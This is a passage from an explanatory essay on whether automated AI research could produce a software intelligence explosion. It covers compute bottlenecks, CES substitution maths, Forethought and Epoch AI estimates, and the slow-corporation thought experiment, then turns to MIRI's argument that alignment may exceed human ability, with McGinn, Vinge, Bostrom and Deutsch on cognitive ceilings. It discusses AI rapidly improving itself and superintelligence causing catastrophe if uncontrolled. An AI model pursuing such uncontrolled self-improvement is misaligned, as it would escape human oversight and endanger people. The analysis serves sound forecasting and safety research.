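Forethought summarises the overall estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress and then a slowdown, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

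Most of the researchers thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said the company already had a queue of experiments waiting for compute. Another could think of many possible improvements, such as better selection of training data, but each would still need testing. Some work, especially in robotics, would also have to wait for data from the physical world. One researcher worried that so many workers would mostly create work for one another, because they would have to review each other's code.

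The researchers disagreed much more about how far extra thinking could stretch the available compute. They estimated that the experimental part of a project would go anywhere from 5% to five times faster without any bugs, and from 5% to ten times faster if people ran experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could make a great difference.

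The gains would probably be largest for small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large experiments have fewer bugs because researchers usually find them in smaller trials first. One researcher thought that fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular purpose) was limited more by a shortage of talent than by a shortage of compute.

Five interviews are too few to show much about what AI researchers in general believe. Forethought found the participants through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. They answered in March 2024, before AI agents were doing much of the work at their companies, and several stressed how unsure they were. In the scenario, the copies also had only human levels of skill. The interviews are therefore better evidence about which obstacles insiders had noticed than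 about the size of the speed-up.

### Where the computing power goes

The companies' spending shows how much they value compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so it includes projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from what people outside OpenAI knew about the models and chips.

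Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, although each company spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. Only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, and it falls to about 12% without a rough estimate for one family of video models.

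More recent figures are larger but do not separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

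Not all the compute used outside the final runs goes to experiments. The remaining 90% at OpenAI includes generating artificial training data and training models that the company never released. Cunningham and colleagues also quote an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how companies allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, research driven by AI took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Unlike the copies in Forethought's scenario, real AI researchers have to share a company's chips with their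 experiments.

Growth in compute also makes it harder to tell what caused recent progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that if AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli thinks this strengthens the case for regulating R&D compute.

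Heavy spending on compute shows that companies consider another experiment worth its price at their present size, but not how much they could achieve with the same compute and 900 times the labour. That depends on how well labour can replace compute.

### The limit when labour is unlimited

Economists can put a number on this with the CES function. It is easier to see the limit after replacing (σ−1)/σ in the formula with a single symbol, ρ (rho):

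I = [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Set compute (K) and labour (L) to 1 at the start, so that the combined input (I) is also 1. When compute and labour are complements, ρ is below zero, and L^ρ gets smaller as L grows. For instance, if ρ = −1, a thousand times the labour makes L^ρ one thousandth. With unlimited labour the second term disappears:

I → [γ × K^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) × K

If compute stays at its present level of 1, research can never go faster than γ^(1/ρ) times its present pace. With a weight on compute (γ) of one half, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−1), or 2, when ρ = −1. The limit is proportional to compute, so quadrupling the chips would quadruple it.

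The weight on compute also matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, which suggests a weight on compute nearer two thirds. Anthropic's 2025 figures also suggest that compute has the larger weight. Its total expenses were about $9.7 billion, and even if everything apart from compute had gone to researchers, compute would have been 59% of its research spending.

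| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 900 times the labour, weight 1/2 | Unlimited labour, weight 1/2 | Unlimited labour, weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 30 | no limit | no limit |

The best-known use of this limit in the AI debate comes from Epoch AI, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the argument at length. If insight and experiments are complements, AI that improves its own algorithms can speed up progress only until experiment compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where economists had found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. That corresponds to a ρ of about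 −0.4 and a limit of about six times the present pace. Epoch AI inferred that an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

Forethought was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at this last figure, but the standard model of research gives a similar one. Suppose each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate when inputs stay the same (β = 1), and extra researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). Unlimited labour then makes progress 5.7 times as fast at first. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so progress is back to its original pace by the time algorithms are 5.7 times as efficient, and it keeps slowing unless compute grows.

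Even if compute limits AI research, such a burst could produce several years of ordinary progress in one. If algorithms now become three times as efficient every year, the 5.7-fold improvement would take about nine months instead of nineteen. With ρ = −0.2, the burst would last until algorithms were 32 times as efficient, which would take less than eleven months instead of more than three years.

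The limit therefore depends heavily on ρ, and the evidence so far does not settle its value. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and about 100 times the present pace. The five researchers' answers do not narrow the range. With equal weights, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, and a speed-up of 20 implies about −0.07. Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, because AI researchers can save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a factory.

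## The case that faster research labour can replace time and compute

Research labour may soon become far more plentiful than chips, which is when the compute limit would matter most. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers leading companies now employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

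People who expect very fast progress think such a workforce could do most of what extra years or chips would. Nobody has seen a company with that much labour, so their best-known argument starts from a company with too little.

### A slow company and an automated one

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. One, the normal company, resembles a leading AI developer a few years from now.

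| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

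The automated company represents a company that works for one calendar year with AI researchers who are 50 times as fast as people, partly because they work around the clock, and so can do 50 years' work in that year. The number of chips differs between the columns only to keep total compute the same.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that the slow company should achieve much less than the normal one, because it has the same compute but far less time, fewer people and nobody outstanding. They guess that the normal company would match the slow company's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as big, since time again grows 50-fold, staff grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, and everyone is now excellent. Automation should therefore make progress at least ten times as fast, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where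 extra labour stops being useful. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is 20 times.

By the same reasoning, someone who thinks 800 ordinary researchers could achieve nearly as much in a week as 4,000 could in a year, given the same total compute, should expect little from automation. The thought experiment tests whether a person's expectations are consistent. The figures of 10 and 20 are guesses.

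### Where the comparison may fail

Greenblatt and Lifland themselves raise the objection that losing labour could hurt a company much more than gaining it would help. They compare labour to water on a farm. A hundredth of the usual water would greatly reduce a wheat harvest, but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly increase it.

The CES function shows how large this difference could be. The table below gives compute and labour equal weights and ignores the quality of staff. It uses Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for duplicated work, which discounts the large increase in staff much more heavily than the small one. Each step up then multiplies useful labour by between 150 and 165.

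| ρ | Slow company, compared with normal | Automated company, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 12 times less progress | 13 times more progress |
| −0.2 | 23 times less | 7 times more |
| −0.4 | 37 times less | 4 times more |

Someone who accepts the bottom row can agree that the slow company would do terribly and still expect only a fourfold gain from automation. The worse we expect the slow company to do, the better that expectation fits the rows in which automation helps least. The thought experiment's conclusion depends on how well labour replaces compute, so we cannot use the thought experiment to find that out.

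Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance of researchers and compute is special. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and people and chips have both remained useful. Companies also can't hire much faster or better employees at any price, so there is no reason to think they already have as much research ability as they can use.

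One argument for this view is a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. If the aliens had our chips, they could wrongly worry that extra labour would stop helping just above their own level. Without experiments or a detailed understanding of how AI research works, we can't rule out that we are in the same position.

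There is some evidence that we are not in the aliens' position. They would have more chips than they could keep busy with carefully planned experiments, while researchers at AI companies have to queue for compute. But even the aliens could use spare chips to search automatically through thousands of designs, so wanting more compute does not prove that labour has stopped helping.

Several readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the slow company has problems unrelated to its staff. Large training runs can take three months, so it couldn't finish one in a week. It would also have 625,000 chips for each researcher and little idea what to do with them. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this and imagine chips that each run 50 times as fast. One reader replied that networks, data collection and deliveries would also have to be 50 times as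 fast, and found it impossible to set all this aside. This reader expected a slow company to get much more done if it had 200,000 chips for 50 years and its staff worked a total of 200 hours, spread evenly over that time.

This also matters for the automated company, because its chips run for only one calendar year. A three-month training run would last twelve and a half years in its researchers' working time, and the company could do only four such runs in sequence. Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison omits this limit, so it is more informative about replacing compute with labour than about replacing the calendar time that experiments take.

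Another reader pointed out that present methods suit the present ratio of labour to compute. Compute grew ten-million-fold, but gradually, so researchers could adapt. A slow company in a world that had always been short of labour might have training runs that finish in a day and software that finds good settings without human help. The reader still expected such a company to be slower than a normal one, but couldn't guess by how much. The automated company would have plenty of labour for redesigning its methods, so this objection weakens the guess of tenfold but gives little reason to expect less from automation.

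A third reader worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. Even with a very harsh penalty for duplication (λ = 0.4), 50 times as many staff would provide about five times as much effective labour, on top of the 50-fold gain in speed.

### Davidson's replies to the compute limit

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues against the CES limit. He thinks economists' values of ρ are a poor guide to AI research because they come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The values also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a staff of median employees with a staff who were all as good as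 the top employee. Their median guess was that the second staff would make progress six times as fast.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could redesign their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a figure of −0.4 taken from manufacturing, but they do not show what the figure for AI research is.

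Davidson also argues that compute matters to research only as a means of running experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers could save more compute by designing better experiments, working at a smaller scale and stopping unpromising runs early. The number of experiments could then keep growing even if the number of chips did not.

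But this would not help if the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. A company that uses the savings to train a more powerful model can then run no more experiments near that model's scale than before. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the CES function to data from four AI companies and got conflicting results, depending on whether the version assumed that research needs experiments of this size.

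Davidson answers with evidence from the past decade. Algorithms have kept improving even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. But research labour also grew and could have made up for the loss. If useful labour grew tenfold while the number of large experiments stayed the same, research would go 2.4 times as fast with ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast with ρ = 0. Measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to distinguish between these two values of ρ.

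The CES formula also gives strange results for a world with little compute. Suppose today's researchers had only an abacus. If they gave compute and labour equal weights and set ρ at −0.4, they would conclude that no amount of compute could make their research more than 5.7 times as fast. A defender of the formula could reply that compute would be the scarce input in that world, so the weights should not be equal.

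We can avoid that problem by setting the weights equal today and working backwards to 2012. If compute was then a ten-millionth of today's level and the number of researchers a thousandth, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only 1.5%. That is hard to believe, because a team of three built AlexNet that year and changed the field. This is strong evidence against a formula in which ρ is −0.4 and the second input is compute, but much weaker evidence against one that uses the number of large experiments instead, because that number has not grown ten-million-fold.

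Davidson's last argument is that AI could improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the compute limit. Companies might learn enough from small experiments, use AI to produce better training data, or build better software around existing models so that they can use tools and work in steps. In principle, enough AI researchers could even work out the result of an experiment by doing all its arithmetic themselves. (They would need chips to run on, so this would not save a real company any compute.)

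Davidson's range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, rests partly on intuition. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. With equal weights, those speed-ups correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. He based these judgments on thinking through what such researchers could do and on talking to people in the field. Someone who doesn't share his intuition has little reason to accept the range.

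He also says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by much more than a thousandfold. But with a thousand times the labour, the formula already gives a speed-up of 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0.

Even so, Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as software improvements alone raising effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

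### How many years of progress could fit into one

In August 2025, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reported a simulation of a company that has just automated its AI research. As in Forethought's earlier interviews, AI copies have increased research labour 900-fold, but this time the number of chips stays constant. Better software provides more research labour, which produces still better software.

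| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. Software alone must therefore advance by six years' worth to produce three years' worth of overall progress. Forethought drew its main inputs at random from these ranges:

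| Input | Range and median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Interviews, a simple formula and judgement |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Data on image-recognition software, with large adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, median 11 | Largely guesses about how efficient learning can become |

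Most of the three-year result comes from the initial speed-up. Even without further acceleration, a company whose software improves eight times as fast gets eight years' worth of software progress in a year, or four years' worth of overall progress. Forethought chose 8 after the interviews suggested 10 or 28, depending on the question, and a Cobb-Douglas formula suggested 15. Forethought also cites the slow company as a reason to expect a large speed-up, but doesn't derive a number from it.

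The simulation uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, so it leaves out the CES limit. In a CES formula with ρ = −0.4, the same increase in labour would make software progress only 4.8 times as fast. At that speed, a year would produce roughly 2.4 years' worth of overall progress.

Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. At the median values, progress accelerates gently at first, with each software doubling taking about 3% less time than the one before. As software approaches its limits, r falls and progress eventually slows.

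Forethought started from a measured r of 1.4 for image-recognition software. It doubled this figure because better training methods also make AI researchers more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. Forethought then lowered the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before automation was complete. The final figure is close to the measured one only because these large adjustments nearly cancel out. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

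More recent work has not settled the value of r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated it for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, used the average of those results to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

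That calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Compute grew quickly over the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill find that giving compute a weight of two thirds reduces the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1, because doubling labour alone then increases the combined input much less than doubling both inputs would.

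Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an intelligence explosion look less likely than it should have. They also left out the fact that some improvements help only with more training compute, an omission that had the opposite effect.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI progress now feeds back into AI research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it is rising.

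They also suggest two ways to measure how well labour can replace compute. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and compare their progress. This would cost less with AI agents than with human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers have some experience of choosing between hiring people and buying chips.

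## The case that researchers' ability sets a ceiling

Some people think that ordinary researchers would never solve the hardest problems, no matter how many there were or how long they worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, holds a view like this about AI alignment. In 2023 he wrote, "I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment", even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He argued that people would have to raise human intelligence first, because today's academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment work from bogus work.

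In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its own research. It reported that Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of ability should stop attempting technical alignment, enhance human minds, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Others at the institute were more hopeful. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed hope for an international halt to the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without such a halt.

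Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest argument for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere near solving it. They also think people are not yet intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had learned to make gold. People can survive such mistakes in most fields, but relying on a mistaken theory of how to control a superintelligence might kill everyone the first time.

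### Three meanings of "too hard"

Someone who calls a problem too hard for today's researchers may mean that human minds cannot form the ideas in the solution. A dog will never learn what a prime number is, however long it has. If alignment is like that for us, neither more time nor more people will help.

A more modest claim is that researchers could find the solution but are very unlikely to find it in any given year. More time would then help, though it might take centuries to make much difference. More researchers would also help, as long as they didn't all try the same approaches.

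Researchers may also be unable to recognise a solution when they have one. They could then publish more every year without making progress, because they would build on wrong results as readily as on right ones. Suppose a solution takes four steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of being right. Researchers who can spot a wrong attempt will try again, and will need eight attempts on average. Those who can't will accept their first attempt at every step and get all four right only one time in 16, and more time won't help them because they think they have finished.

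Most fields avoid this problem because their mistakes eventually show. If an engineer's theory is wrong, the bridge falls down and other engineers learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers may not get a second chance. Suppose a field has a 0.5% chance each year of finding a correct theory and a 5% chance of finding a convincing but wrong one, and builds a superintelligence using whichever comes first. Its chance of success is about 4% with ten years and 9% with a hundred. It is still about 9% with a thousand, because the field is ten times as likely to find a wrong theory first.

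Yudkowsky makes this complaint about judgement in his 2023 statement. It does not imply that the solution is beyond human understanding, and he and Soares say they think it is not. But people often hear "we would not solve it in 50 years" as "we could never solve it", and the two call for different responses. Better tests could make up for a field's poor judgement, but they would not help if people were unable to form the necessary ideas.

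### What a long failure shows

A simple model helps to separate a ceiling from very long odds. Let h be the chance that a field solves a problem in any one year, and assume that h never changes and that researchers recognise a solution when they find it. The chance of success within n years is then:

1 − (1 − h)^n

The values of h in the table are illustrations. Nobody has measured h for alignment.

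| Yearly chance (h) | Success within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Years until success is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 138 |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 1,386 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Someone can expect alignment researchers to fail for 50 years without believing that their ability sets a ceiling, because failure over that period is more likely than not if h, the chance of success each year, is below about 1.4%.

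As long as h is above zero, more time, more researchers and greater ability can substitute for one another. If h is 0.5% a year, a field has a 39% chance of success in a century. Abler researchers with a yearly chance of 5% would have about the same chance in ten years. So would ten groups of the original researchers, if their searches were independent. If h is zero, the same researchers have no chance of success, however long they work or however many groups they form.

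The difficulty is that very long odds look much like a ceiling from the outside. Suppose we start with even odds that h is zero or 0.5%, and the field then fails for a hundred years. Failure was certain if h was zero and 61% likely if h was 0.5%. Our confidence in a ceiling should therefore rise from 50% only to 1/(1 + 0.61), or about 62%. It would take nearly 600 years of failure to make us 95% confident. (A century of failure would count heavily against an h of 5%, because a field with those odds would fail for that long less than one time in a hundred.)

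MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. On the same assumptions, the years of failure since then should raise our estimate from 50% to about 53%. Even that increase is too large, because few people were working on the problem for much of that time. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

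In reality, h would change over time. If better tools and earlier discoveries doubled it every 20 years, starting from 0.5%, the chance of success within a century would be 96% instead of 39%. It could also fall as researchers used up their most promising ideas. Either way, a short record of failure is weak evidence of a ceiling, so anyone who believes in one needs another reason.

### Ideas that a mind cannot form

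Philosophers have looked for such a reason in the way minds work. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, but presumably no monkey will ever have the concept of an electron. McGinn expects human minds to be closed to some theories too.

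A creature may also be able to ask a question it cannot answer. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could wonder why solid objects behave as they do, but it could never find out, because it could not arrive at the idea of atoms.

McGinn's example of a gap in what humans can understand is how the brain produces consciousness. People can learn what their experiences are like by looking inward, but not how the brain gives rise to them. McGinn argues that studying the brain reveals only more physical facts. The case rests on these two arguments, because McGinn calls the long failure to solve the problem only "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". McGinn also points out that the philosopher John Locke thought people could never know the true nature of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

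In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Edis reply that McGinn confuses having a correct theory with finding it easy to imagine. Mathematicians can work out how many edges a four-dimensional cube has, even though they can't picture one. Physicists predict the results of quantum experiments with extreme accuracy and still find the theory bewildering. Feeling baffled by consciousness is therefore weak evidence that people will never have a correct theory of it.

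This reply is strongest where people can test the theory. Physicists can trust quantum mechanics without picturing it because experiments keep confirming it. Boudry and colleagues also describe how experienced physicists often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, whereas beginners have to trust the mathematics. Alignment researchers who could not run a decisive experiment would need that intuition much more than physicists do.

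To apply McGinn's argument to alignment, someone would have to identify an idea that alignment requires and explain why people can't form it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not attempt this, and do not need to, since they think the problem is solvable.

### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated the limits of extra time. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a single human insight. He called a mind like ours but much faster "weak superhumanity", and a different and better kind of mind "strong superhumanity".

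Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines a large number of lesser minds, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These correspond roughly to serial speed, parallel labour and ability. Bostrom thought that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that speed and numbers could not, at least not directly.

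If that is true of AI research, the ability of future AI researchers matters a great deal. The digital copies in Forethought's interviews supply 900 times as much labour but are no cleverer than the employees they copy. Like Vinge's dog, they could fail at a problem that needed a better kind of mind, however much labour they supplied.

Vinge's dog example shows that some minds have ceilings, but we can't infer from it where ours is or whether alignment is too hard for us. Dogs also lack most of what lets people make use of a thousand years, such as the ability to write down what they have learned, criticise one another's theories and teach a later generation to start where they left off.

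Time can also be useful without understanding. Natural selection involves no understanding, yet over hundreds of millions of years it has produced eyes, wings and human brains. This worked because organisms that functioned badly left fewer descendants, so each generation started from designs that had already passed a reliable test. This suggests that the quality of feedback may matter as much as the quality of the mind.

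A fast mind might also use its time to build a better one. Vinge conceded in an aside that a dog's mind might do more if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Bostrom likewise thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Researchers may therefore be able to get past the limit on what they can solve directly by improving minds, provided that this is easier than the original problem.

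### Deutsch's case against a ceiling

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. His argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) starts from the fact that any computer that can carry out a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch regards thinking as a form of computation and the brain as a computer of this universal kind. He concludes that a human brain can think anything an AI can, apart from limits on speed and memory, which technology can make up for.

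Deutsch had made a related argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in response to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something no such aid could supply, Deutsch thought, then Rees's suggestion amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

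That last step needs more support, because a theory can be natural and still be beyond a particular kind of mind, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch needs the further claim that human minds, unlike chimpanzee minds, are universal, and the fact about computers doesn't establish that they are universal in what they can understand. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the argument, several readers objected that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With enough paper, a patient person could simulate an expert's brain by hand and learn nothing about the expert's subject.

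One of these readers thought a person might come to understand anything if engineers very gradually added hardware to their brain. But the improved person might be no more able to explain the result to the original one than an adult is to explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked how the theory fits the differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people have learned different things and have different interests. He compared them to an English speaker who will never learn Mandarin because it isn't worth the effort. Patel thought inherited differences in ability were a simpler explanation,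 and cited the similar test scores of identical twins who grew up apart.

For a research project with a deadline, it may not matter who is right about this. If becoming able to solve a problem takes a different upbringing and decades of learning, the people working on it now still can't solve it in time.

Deutsch also told Patel that some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe. So even if he is right that no explanation is beyond human minds in principle, h could be 0.05% or smaller. His view also overlaps with Yudkowsky's, because he expects people to keep up with faster and larger minds by adding technology to their own, which is a form of intelligence augmentation.

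### What notation, tools and institutions add

People already think with a lot of help. Most can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, but few can do it in their heads. Boudry and colleagues distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from those of a brain working with writing, mathematics, computers and other people. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, yet the scientific community as a whole does.

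In one thought experiment, extraterrestrial scientists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and study its people. They might conclude that brains adapted to slow, medium-sized objects could never understand curved space or quantum physics. People now understand both, though human brains have changed little since then. The visitors would be wrong because they judged the brains without considering what people might later invent to help them think.

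For this reason Boudry and colleagues think that anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond us has to show that no possible combination of aids would help. That is very hard to show. They expect each advance to take more effort than the last, so that science slows down but doesn't come to a sudden stop. In the model above, h may keep falling but never reach zero.

The visitors were wrong about what would happen over 40,000 years, but at almost any point in that period, a forecast that nobody would understand quantum physics within the next 50 years would have been right. New aids to thought can remove a ceiling on researchers' ability but still arrive too late for a particular project.

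Deutsch's account of prehistory illustrates how little time achieves by itself. He believes that people had adequate brains for hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing improved, because their cultures punished new ideas so thoroughly that children grew up unable to have any. This is a conjecture about societies that left few traces. But if it is even partly right, people with the same brains can have almost no chance of making a discovery in a given year in one society and a high chance in another. Deutsch notes that even population size has mattered less than culture, and gives the example of ancient Athens, which achieved far more than the rest of the world at the time.

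That suggests a different remedy for the problem Yudkowsky described. A better institution might be able to tell real alignment work from bogus work, even if a bureaucracy can't. Chemical knowledge began to accumulate when people with the same kind of brain as the alchemists weighed their materials, published their methods and repeated one another's experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that chemists could make thousands of mistakes and survive to correct them. So the disagreement is partly about how much alignment researchers can learn from mistakes with AI systems too weak to be dangerous, and whether those lessons would still hold for a superintelligence.

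### Whether smarter people would judge better

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to notice and correct their own biases. They would still make mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident, and the ideas they expected to work would work. Einstein is the main evidence that something like this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very few clues, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

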